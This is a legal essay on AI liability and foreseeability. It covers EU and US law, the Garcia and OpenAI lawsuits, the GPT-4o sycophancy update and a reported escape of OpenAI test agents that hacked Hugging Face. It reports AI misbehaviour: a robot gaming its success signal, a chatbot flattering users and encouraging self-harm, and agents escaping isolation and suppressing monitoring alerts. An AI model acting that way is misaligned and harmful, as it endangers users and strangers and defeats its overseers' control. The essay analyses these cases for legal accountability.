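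At the time of the survey, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Hungary rewrote part of its Civil Code, Croatia amended its law on obligations, and Lithuania passed a separate act. Twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. After the survey, Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

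Delay in transposing the directive into national law matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until a member state transposes it, judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to make that law cover everything the directive does.

### A home robot eight months after sale

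Suppose a German family buys a new home robot in March 2027. The manufacturer sends it updates, and the robot also learns from the household, counting a job as a success if nobody has to ask for it again. By November it has learned to leave the laundry basket on the stairs, because somebody always carries it up from there. A visiting grandmother trips over the basket and breaks her hip.

She can claim even though she did not buy the robot. Burton would first have compared it with others of the same model to decide whether it was defective. If only this robot has the habit, it resembles the infected bag of blood, and the court should easily find it defective. If every robot picked up the habit from a shared update, the court has to consider what safety people may expect of the model as a whole. She should succeed either way, even if the manual mentioned unexpected learning, because few people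 would accept a robot that puts obstacles on stairs.

The habit is also a kind of feedback loop, because the robot's behaviour changes what the family does and the robot learns from the family's response. The AI Act's rule would help her only if the robot counts as high-risk, the rule applies by then, and a misplaced basket is a "biased" output.

Suppose a woman falls over a basket on her stairs and claims that her household robot has learned to leave baskets there. Causation may depend on who left this one. If she has shown that the robot has this habit, a fall on the stairs is typical of the defect, and the court must presume that the defect caused her fall. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with a log showing that the robot was charging all morning. Without logs it may be unable to do so, which gives it a reason to keep them even where no law requires it. If her teenage grandson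 had encouraged the habit for fun, the manufacturer would still owe her the full amount, though her damages could be reduced if she was careless herself.

The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe in March, because the manufacturer still controls the software. Its remaining option is the development-risk defence. That defence should fail if engineers had already reported that robots trained on people's reactions leave jobs half done for someone else to finish, even if no report mentioned laundry or stairs. The manufacturer has a stronger case if nobody had described anything similar.

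The grandmother's best reply is that the defect was the robot's lack of a rule against leaving things on stairs. Everyone knows that objects on stairs are dangerous, and a manufacturer can forbid an outcome without predicting how the robot might learn to cause it. This reply should work for most familiar household dangers, but it is less useful when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had thought to forbid. In Finland she would not need this reply, because the manufacturer could not use the defence.

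### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, on fault-based claims. It would have helped people who sue a careless deployer or whose losses fall outside product liability. If a claimant proved certain kinds of carelessness and showed that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the carelessness influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

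The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In its work programme that February, it gave "no foreseeable agreement" among the legislators as the reason. Stanciuc links the withdrawal to the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Socialist Brando Benifei also discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

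Kokalari's answer is incomplete because rules about how to build a system do not by themselves compensate anyone. The 2024 directive allows individuals but not businesses to claim compensation, and it probably does not cover someone harmed by a model still in internal testing. The hospital that lost its records would have to rely on contract or national negligence law, where it may still have to prove how a careless update led CodeBot to help the criminal.

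## American lawsuits over chatbots and AI agents

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's 2024 directive. People who think a chatbot or an AI agent has harmed them must rely on older law about negligence, defective products and unfair business practices. Judges have so far decided mainly whether such claims may go ahead, so most of the allegations have not been proven.

### Garcia: a teenager and a companion chatbot

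In 2022, Character Technologies launched an app on which people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

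Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty, because the law does not generally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide. Florida makes an exception for a hospital or anyone else that takes a person into custody. Garcia accepted that nobody had physical custody of her son. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that.

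Conway found a duty on another basis. In McCain v. Florida Power (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Conway thought Garcia's allegations met both conditions, because they described at length what the defendants knew about the dangers before releasing the app. Garcia alleged, for example, that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text, and that Google had refused the founders' request to release an earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies.

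The McCain test combines risk creation with foreseeability. It is easy to satisfy because it concerns only the general danger of an activity. Whether the particular injury was foreseeable is a question of proximate cause, which Florida courts normally leave to the jury. Conway therefore did not have to decide whether a user's suicide was closely enough connected to the app's design.

On causation, the defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant ignored the warnings that were given. But Conway knew of no rule that a claimant must allege a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

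Conway also held that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to exclude indecent content. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a but-for claim, which Garcia would have had to prove at trial, and doing so might have been difficult. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the app, had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. The defendants could have compared his case with *Wilsher*, in which a baby's blindness had five possible causes.

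The order contains little about learning after release. Garcia alleged that the company used her son's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data for its models. Conway considered this allegation only under the claim for unjust enrichment, which she allowed to proceed. Her distinction between design and content would be harder to apply to a system that keeps learning from its users, because training on their reactions can change its output without anyone redesigning the app.

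### Both tests on Garcia's facts

On the alleged facts, Garcia passes the foreseeability test if the court describes the harm as emotional injury to a child who takes a chatbot for a real companion. If the court describes the harm as suicide, it is less certain that the harm was foreseeable when the app came out in 2022. But the company kept running the app, so a court could also consider anything the company had learned by early 2024.

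Under the risk-increase test, the outcome depends largely on which design choice Garcia challenges. An app without age checks is riskier for a fourteen-year-old than one whose checks keep children out. If she challenges the chatbot's human mannerisms, she needs evidence that children are safer with chatbots that sound more like machines.

The tests could give different results if the company proved that its app prevented more suicides among lonely teenagers than it contributed to. The danger to some children would still be foreseeable. But the app would have lowered the overall risk compared with no app, so Garcia's claim would fail the risk-increase test unless the court used a safer version of the app as the baseline. A safer version is the right baseline in negligence, since her complaint was about how the company designed the app.

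In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide these questions in her case. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits. He thought such early wins might give claimants false hope, though he also thought their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The settlement does not show which is more likely, but it does suggest that surviving a motion to dismiss is valuable to a claimant even when the ruling decides little about the law.

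### What Tay showed about learning from users

Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016, is the best-known early example of a chatbot learning badly from the public. Microsoft apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind that occurred. Learning was only part of the problem, because some of the worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed.

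Since Tay, developers have had to expect deliberate sabotage, but the episode is weaker evidence about users who mean no harm and reward the answers they like.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Learning from well-meaning users contributed to a failure at OpenAI nine years later. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It withdrew the update within days.

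During training, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

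The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy, and the company had not told its testers to look for it. Some testers still thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The update had been trained partly to win those ratings, so the trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

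Suppose the updated model encouraged a user who was becoming delusional that weekend to do something dangerous. The foreseeability test should favour the user if the court describes the harm as injury from a chatbot that agrees too readily, because OpenAI has said that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update. OpenAI's lawyers would prefer a narrower description, in which several individually harmless changes combined to cause an effect that no test had detected. On that description the case looks more like *Doughty*, where the molten salt erupted because of a reaction nobody had known about.

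The risk-increase test avoids that argument, and the baseline is unusually clear because OpenAI restored the previous version. If the updated version encouraged the dangerous act far more often than the previous one in repeated runs of the user's conversation, the update raised the risk, whether or not anyone could have predicted how its parts would interact.

For other users, the foreseeability test would be easier to pass than the risk-creation test. The previous version may also have flattered people, though less. If both versions would have encouraged a user equally, the user suffered a foreseeable kind of harm, but the update did not make that harm more likely. This user would have to argue that the earlier version was itself careless or defective, which requires comparing it with a different baseline.

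OpenAI's published explanation of the failure also affects later cases, because any developer that trains a chatbot on users' approval has since had notice of the possible results, including harm to mental health.

### Death and self-harm suits against OpenAI

The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, but the lawsuits over ChatGPT make broader complaints. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a suit by a Canadian mother whose daughter killed herself. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) covers a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported in November that families were in a San Francisco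 court to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so that the case does not depend on one test. California limits the duty to warn to dangers that were known or knowable, so OpenAI can defend against the warning claims by arguing that it could not have known of the danger. That argument is less useful against the strict liability claim over design, because California juries may judge a design with hindsight.

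OpenAI will find it hard to call this kind of harm unforeseeable, since some of its hundreds of millions of users are bound to be suicidal or delusional. Claimants are more likely to struggle to prove causation. Someone who was already very ill faced a high risk without ChatGPT, and to prove factual cause from statistics alone, the claimant must show that the lack of safeguards more than doubled that risk. The conversations may be better evidence. If ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged a user who was hesitating, a jury may infer from the messages that the harm would not have happened without that encouragement.

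State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A federal judge returned that case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In October eight more states sued separately but with the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in their complaints. Suits about deceiving consumers depend mainly on what a company told the public, so the states may not have to show that ChatGPT caused any one person's death.

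### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a second suit, by Reese Gourley.

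Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months and that it answered his questions about weapons. She says the conversations together "would have led any thinking human" to realise he was planning imminent harm. In her view, ChatGPT either failed to infer the threat from what he had said or had never been properly designed to recognise such a threat, and OpenAI should have had a person review such conversations.

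The shooting took place eight days before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, so the update could not have contributed to it. Joshi alleges that OpenAI had already received internal warnings in 2024 that GPT-4o's way of engaging users was sycophantic and manipulative. News From The States quotes a complaint over the shooting that calls ChatGPT's answers the "foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged. To show causation, the family alleges that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm, CyberScoop reports.

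Joshi made a stronger claim in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that "OpenAI knew this would happen." An OpenAI spokesperson denied wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company then asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also relied on the First Amendment, and Joshi opposed that defense in a reply described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

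To decide foreseeability, the court asks whether a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have expected some users to seek help with violence, and almost any company would. OpenAI may be right that none of its staff knew about this man's plan, but the test does not require that knowledge, so OpenAI and Joshi are partly arguing about different things. Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* supports Joshi's argument on duty of care. It does not bind the judge in Joshi's case, who sits in another district, but both courts apply Florida law.

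OpenAI's argument is stronger against the claim that it should have alerted the police, because a duty to report one person usually depends on knowing something about that person. Joshi answers that the warning signs were in conversations on OpenAI's computers. This raises the new question of whether a company "knows" what its software has processed but no employee has read. The court could avoid that question by asking whether reasonable monitoring would have found the signs.

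The result of the risk-increase test depends heavily on what OpenAI did wrong. If it was careless in answering factual questions, OpenAI can argue that a search engine would have supplied the same facts, so its answers hardly changed the chance of a shooting. Joshi could then fail this test even though the danger was entirely foreseeable. She has a better case if the carelessness was encouraging the shooter or failing to pass the conversations to a human reviewer, because a version of ChatGPT that discouraged him or alerted a reviewer would have made the attack less likely.

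That second baseline assumes that OpenAI had a duty to design ChatGPT that way. Compared with a world without ChatGPT, the lack of a reviewer added no danger of its own. The court must therefore decide what OpenAI owed strangers before it can determine whether the risk increased.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

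The agents were experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in did not result from anything a released product had learned from its users, so it shows how the two tests apply to unexpected behaviour by AI agents, but not how they apply to learning after release.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of profits.

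Foreseeability is central to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's account. He claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and calls it the "predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

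Any of those incidents that happened before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected something of the kind, but later ones would not help on that point. Bonta also alleges, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That disclosure supports an order about the company's future conduct, but because of its date it is weak evidence of what the company should have foreseen in the summer.

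OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This defence may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected agents to misbehave.

California does not have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness injured a particular person, so the two tests do not apply to its suit in the way they would to a private claim. They would apply if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence. On the alleged facts, Hugging Face should pass the foreseeability test, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack and had isolated them from the internet in case they attacked something outside. For the same reason, the break-in was within the risk that made poor isolation careless. OpenAI could describe the harm narrowly, as an attack by hundreds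 of agents on one particular company, but similar arguments failed in *Hughes* and in the case of the burning rat.

The risk-increase test gives the same result if the baseline is the same evaluation with better isolation and monitoring. OpenAI might prefer to argue that evaluations make everyone safer, because a developer that skips them may release a dangerous model without knowing it. This argument should fail against a claim about isolation, because the careful alternative to a badly isolated test is a well-isolated one, not an untested release. It is stronger against Bonta's broader complaint that OpenAI should not have developed such models without the necessary safeguards.

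If OpenAI proved that agents had never behaved this way before July and that no expert had predicted it, Hugging Face's claim might fail the foreseeability test but still meet the risk-creation test, because poor isolation would have raised the chance of a break-in.

Bonta also relies on harm that has not happened. Barmann reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A private claimant in negligence normally has to wait for an injury, but a state alleging a public nuisance can ask a court to remove a danger before it injures anyone. In such a suit, the size of the risk matters more than how it would cause a particular harm, but the court has to judge that size without an accident to examine.

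### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI alleged to have caused harm cannot raise the defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This prevents a defendant from using a description such as the Associated Press's, that OpenAI's system had hacked another company "on its own", to argue that the system, and not the company, caused the harm.

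Defendants may still present other defences under the law, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may argue that someone else was partly at fault. The law should apply to private claims under Californian law, such as those before the San Francisco court. It is less clear whether it applies to Bonta's suit, because its wording refers to harm to the plaintiff, which in that suit is the state.

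AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that it should escape liability because its chatbot taught itself to encourage delusions, but the developer may still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen that the chatbot would learn to do so. Both arguments rely on the same facts, but the second also requires evidence about what people knew and what testing would have revealed, and a developer that had ignored earlier reports of sycophancy would probably lose.

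AB 316 makes little difference under the risk-increase test, because if careless retraining made a chatbot more likely to encourage delusions, it does not matter how independently the chatbot acted afterwards. The law matters more under the foreseeability test, where a defendant could otherwise have argued that the AI's unexpected decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation. A hospital or other deployer also loses that argument, but it can still blame the developer that retrained the system.

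## Proposals for adapting or replacing foreseeability in AI cases

California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it still lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. Legal scholars disagree about when that argument should succeed. Most would keep foreseeability in some form, but either describe the foreseeable harm broadly or make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A few would drop the foreseeability requirement for some systems.

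*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives an example useful for comparing the proposals. A hospital lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer says the mistake came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated.

### Describing the harm broadly

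Herbosch would leave the foreseeability test as it is, because the category of harm is usually obvious. A system that reads medical scans may misread one, and a self-driving car may hit something. AI systems are widely known to make mistakes, so a business that relies on one is taking a risk, and courts are used to deciding whether a risk was reasonable. In the scheduling case, a court would consider whether the hospital chose a suitable agent and whether anyone checked its schedules. The developer would have to show that it built a reliable agent and told the hospital how to use it safely. If the agent kept learning, Herbosch would also expect the developer to keep accurate performance logs.

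This works best for systems with a limited job. Herbosch writes about "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks, and accepts that more autonomous systems might cause kinds of harm that nobody could predict. That reservation has become more important since 2025. Ramakrishnan points out that one foundation model can serve as a programmer, a research assistant and a customer-service representative. If its developer must expect every kind of harm that people in those jobs can do, the category is too broad to limit liability much. If a court chooses a narrower category, the developer can again argue that the harm fell outside it.

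Gabriel Weil, whose *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* is due to appear in 2027, also favours a broad reading of foreseeability. As Abungu describes Weil's proposal, a developer would be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Weil would make this change at the proximate cause stage.

Abungu would instead change the duty stage, where the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start by presuming a duty, but a judge can deny it on policy grounds. In New York, judges look closely at the circumstances, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. The dead patient's family is most likely to lose in a state like New York, where the judge may accept the developer's account and dismiss the claim. Kentucky's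 courts gave up a similar approach, mainly because judges were ending too many cases in defendants' favour before trial.

Abungu would have courts like New York's treat personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as a foreseeable category of harm when the defendant developed the agent. The family could then establish a duty without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. In states like Iowa, a judge could deny a duty only in extraordinary cases, such as ones raising serious national security concerns. In either state, the developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care or that this particular injury was unforeseeable. The proposal does not cover purely financial losses or systems that work under close human supervision.

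### Whether developers chose unpredictability

Abungu favours helping claimants because developers chose to build systems they cannot predict. Engineers simplify a problem by leaving parts of it out, which computer scientists call abstraction. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, need not consider where the water and beans will come from. Abungu argues that developers make a similar choice when they train a large neural network for accuracy without insisting on being able to explain its decisions, or when they give an agent a goal and let it find its own methods. They could have used a simpler model, such as a decision tree, whose steps a person can follow. Abungu concludes that developers who chose performance over predictability should not escape liability because the result was unpredictable.

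The weakness of this argument is that a decision tree cannot do most of what people want from an AI agent. For many products, the only alternative to using an opaque model is not to make the product. Abungu replies, correctly, that a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it, but someone must still show that it was careless. The argument is more convincing when applied to learning after release. A developer can often freeze a model and still have a useful product, so letting it keep learning is much more clearly a choice.

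Torts scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a different objection to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They rely partly on the familiar point that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that developers might respond by building more transparent systems.

The first answer also shows that the reform is modest, because the developer in the scheduling case could tell the jury the same story about an unexpected interaction. Abungu concedes that the argument about chosen unpredictability also applies to proximate cause, but thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance on that question. The family therefore gains a trial or, more probably, a settlement. In Florida the family would gain little, because the duty test that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia* already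 covers any general and foreseeable risk.

The family may have a weaker claim under English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, thinks the developer of a foundation model may owe no duty of care for outputs it could not have foreseen. That seems reasonable if the developer supplies a general model to thousands of businesses and never learns what most of them do with it. It is harder to defend if the developer retrains the model on those businesses' data, because it can then see how they use it.

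Abungu would object that the developer caused its own inability to foresee the output. Moving foreseeability out of the duty stage would matter less in England, where negligence trials have no jury and the same judge normally decides every element. The change would mainly protect English claimants from losing before the court hears the evidence.

### Making the developer show its tests

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people who could foresee AI harms have the least incentive to look for them. Ordinary people tend to assume that a machine that talks or drives like a person will also make the kinds of mistakes a person makes. Developers know that it may not, and they can run tests, but the results may be used against them in court.

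Rane's main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The pedestrian was crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Any human driver knows people do this, but the car's software did not account for it. Nobody outside the company could easily find out whether the software could not recognise such pedestrians at all, or recognised most of them and missed an unusual one. In a later case over Tesla's Autopilot, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover crash data that the defence said it did not have. A jury then returned a verdict of $329 million.

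Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming people. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of its system's behaviour, having independent testers try the system on a representative sample of actual uses, and letting outsiders check the data and code behind the results. In the scheduling case, the developer would need to show that it had tested the agent on data like the hospital's, rather than simply say that the mistake was unpredictable.

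The second presumption is very broad. It covers surgery, driving and much of medicine, including uses in which AI might be safer than people, and Rane leaves courts to decide how much testing is enough. Disclosure may also hurt a well-meaning company. If it reports that its car sometimes fails to notice pedestrians, the report warns customers but also gives an injured pedestrian strong evidence that the company foresaw the accident. Rane suggests that regulators could sometimes protect companies that disclose such dangers. Without that protection, the proposal might discourage disclosure, which it is meant to reward.

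Rane also exaggerates how secretive developers are, writing that the makers of the main closed systems do not publicly reveal any testing of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI did describe the testing that missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only after releasing the model. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, though this falls far short of letting outsiders check their tests.

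Rane would require a new review whenever someone puts a system to a new use, such as selling a tool built for bail decisions to help with sentencing, but says little about a system that does the same job and changes by learning after release. A test of one version may reveal little about a version released days later, especially for a product that changes as often as Cursor's coding model. Rane does cite the EU AI Act's rule that some systems need a fresh assessment after a significant change. By the same reasoning, a developer that retrains its system should have to renew its evidence. Automated tests could keep up with frequent updates, but independent testers probably could not.

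### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would make it easier for claimants to prove carelessness. Under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Many states apply a similar rule in product liability when a product plainly malfunctions. Ramakrishnan would extend this rule to negligence claims about AI models. If a model clearly malfunctioned, the claimant could take the question of breach to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

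Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers harmful behaviour that would be a serious wrong, such as a crime, if a human did it. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. Encouraging a user's suicide or breaking into another company's computers would count as a malfunction. The scheduling error is a less certain case. Most people would expect the agent not to put a dying patient behind a routine operation, but they would not expect perfect judgment between two urgent cases.

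The rule would help people who cannot find an expert witness. Few people outside the leading companies understand the most advanced models well enough to testify about them, and many of those few used to work for the companies or depend on them for access. The rule would also cover models that cause harm before release, which product liability may not cover.

*Res ipsa loquitur* is harder to apply to AI models because it lets a jury infer carelessness only from accidents that careful people usually avoid. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, somebody was probably careless, because barrels rarely fall when people handle them properly. An AI model may misbehave even after thorough testing, so its misbehaviour is weaker evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan's rule partly allows for this, because the jury need not find against the developer, which can present its test results and argue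 that it did everything reasonable. The rule seems fair when a model encourages suicide, but less fair when a model makes an ordinary mistake.

The claimant could reach the jury on breach without proving what the developer should have foreseen. The developer could still argue at the proximate cause stage that the harm was unforeseeable. The rule suits systems that learn after release because it applies to what the model did when the harm occurred, however it acquired the behaviour.

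Ramakrishnan also proposes widening developers' duty of care to include taking care not to release agents that commit fraud and other serious wrongs. Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial loss, so the victim of a fraud committed by an AI agent may have no claim against the agent's developer. A general duty to prevent financial loss would be too broad, since it could make a programming teacher liable for a pupil's later fraud. The closest precedent is a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank that knew or should have known its employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be too aggressive a step for many courts to hold developers liable for their models as employers are for their employees.

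### Strict liability for some systems

Weil would go further and impose strict liability for the most dangerous systems, as American courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Foreseeability would still matter, because under the Restatement (Third) an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity must also be uncommon. Developing the most advanced models is uncommon, but using a chatbot is now common, so the rule would be easier to apply to developers than to their customers.

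Strict liability alone does not help with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same danger. The following figures are invented. Suppose that releasing a system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that the company could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million of it. If the same danger is also likely to cause ten minor accidents, the court could recover the difference by adding $90 million to the damages for each:

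extra damages per accident = (expected harm − expected payment) ÷ expected number of smaller accidents

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If each minor accident did $1 million of harm, the extra damages would be ninety times the compensation. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so the change would probably need legislation, which might itself be unconstitutional. Somebody would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. An expert can do that only for a danger that somebody has already described, so this form of liability would also depend on foresight.

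Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people who do not pay for it. If a free model helps millions of students and one criminal, strict liability makes the developer pay for the crime, even though the developer cannot charge the students. This is a good objection to strict liability for misuse of a widely useful model, but a weaker one when a model causes harm that nobody asked it to cause.

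Herbosch suggests another route to strict liability, which is to treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect. If the "product" is the set of numbers that produces a model's answers, the training data resembles a component used to make it. This argument could help someone injured after a developer retrained its system on users' mistakes, because each retraining would make a new product. It would not help if the hospital had done the retraining, because the defect would have arisen after the sale.

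Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule could work for every kind of AI. They think other scholars have worried too much about opaque models, because a court can often decide whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its decision. They would therefore use negligence for some kinds of AI or harm, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. They recognise that this goes against the history of tort law, in which judges have gradually replaced many separate rules with fairly uniform standards.

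That approach seems sensible for a self-driving car but is harder to apply to a general assistant, which may give medical advice, write software and insult people. Each side would argue for the category that suited it. Learning after release makes the category harder to settle, because an assistant sold for office work may gradually become a source of medical advice. A court could avoid some of the argument by choosing the rule according to what the system was doing when it caused the harm, rather than what its developer sold it to do.

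### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers who publish certain technical information from some claims over professionals' use of their systems. Rane's proposal contains a similar bargain but sets much more demanding tests.

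In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A statutory duty would achieve much of what Abungu wants from judges, because a company could no longer deny owing one. But "care" normally means guarding against foreseeable dangers, so courts would probably still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a company had breached its duty. Claimants might also lose the benefit of state laws such as AB 316.

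The following month, Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue.

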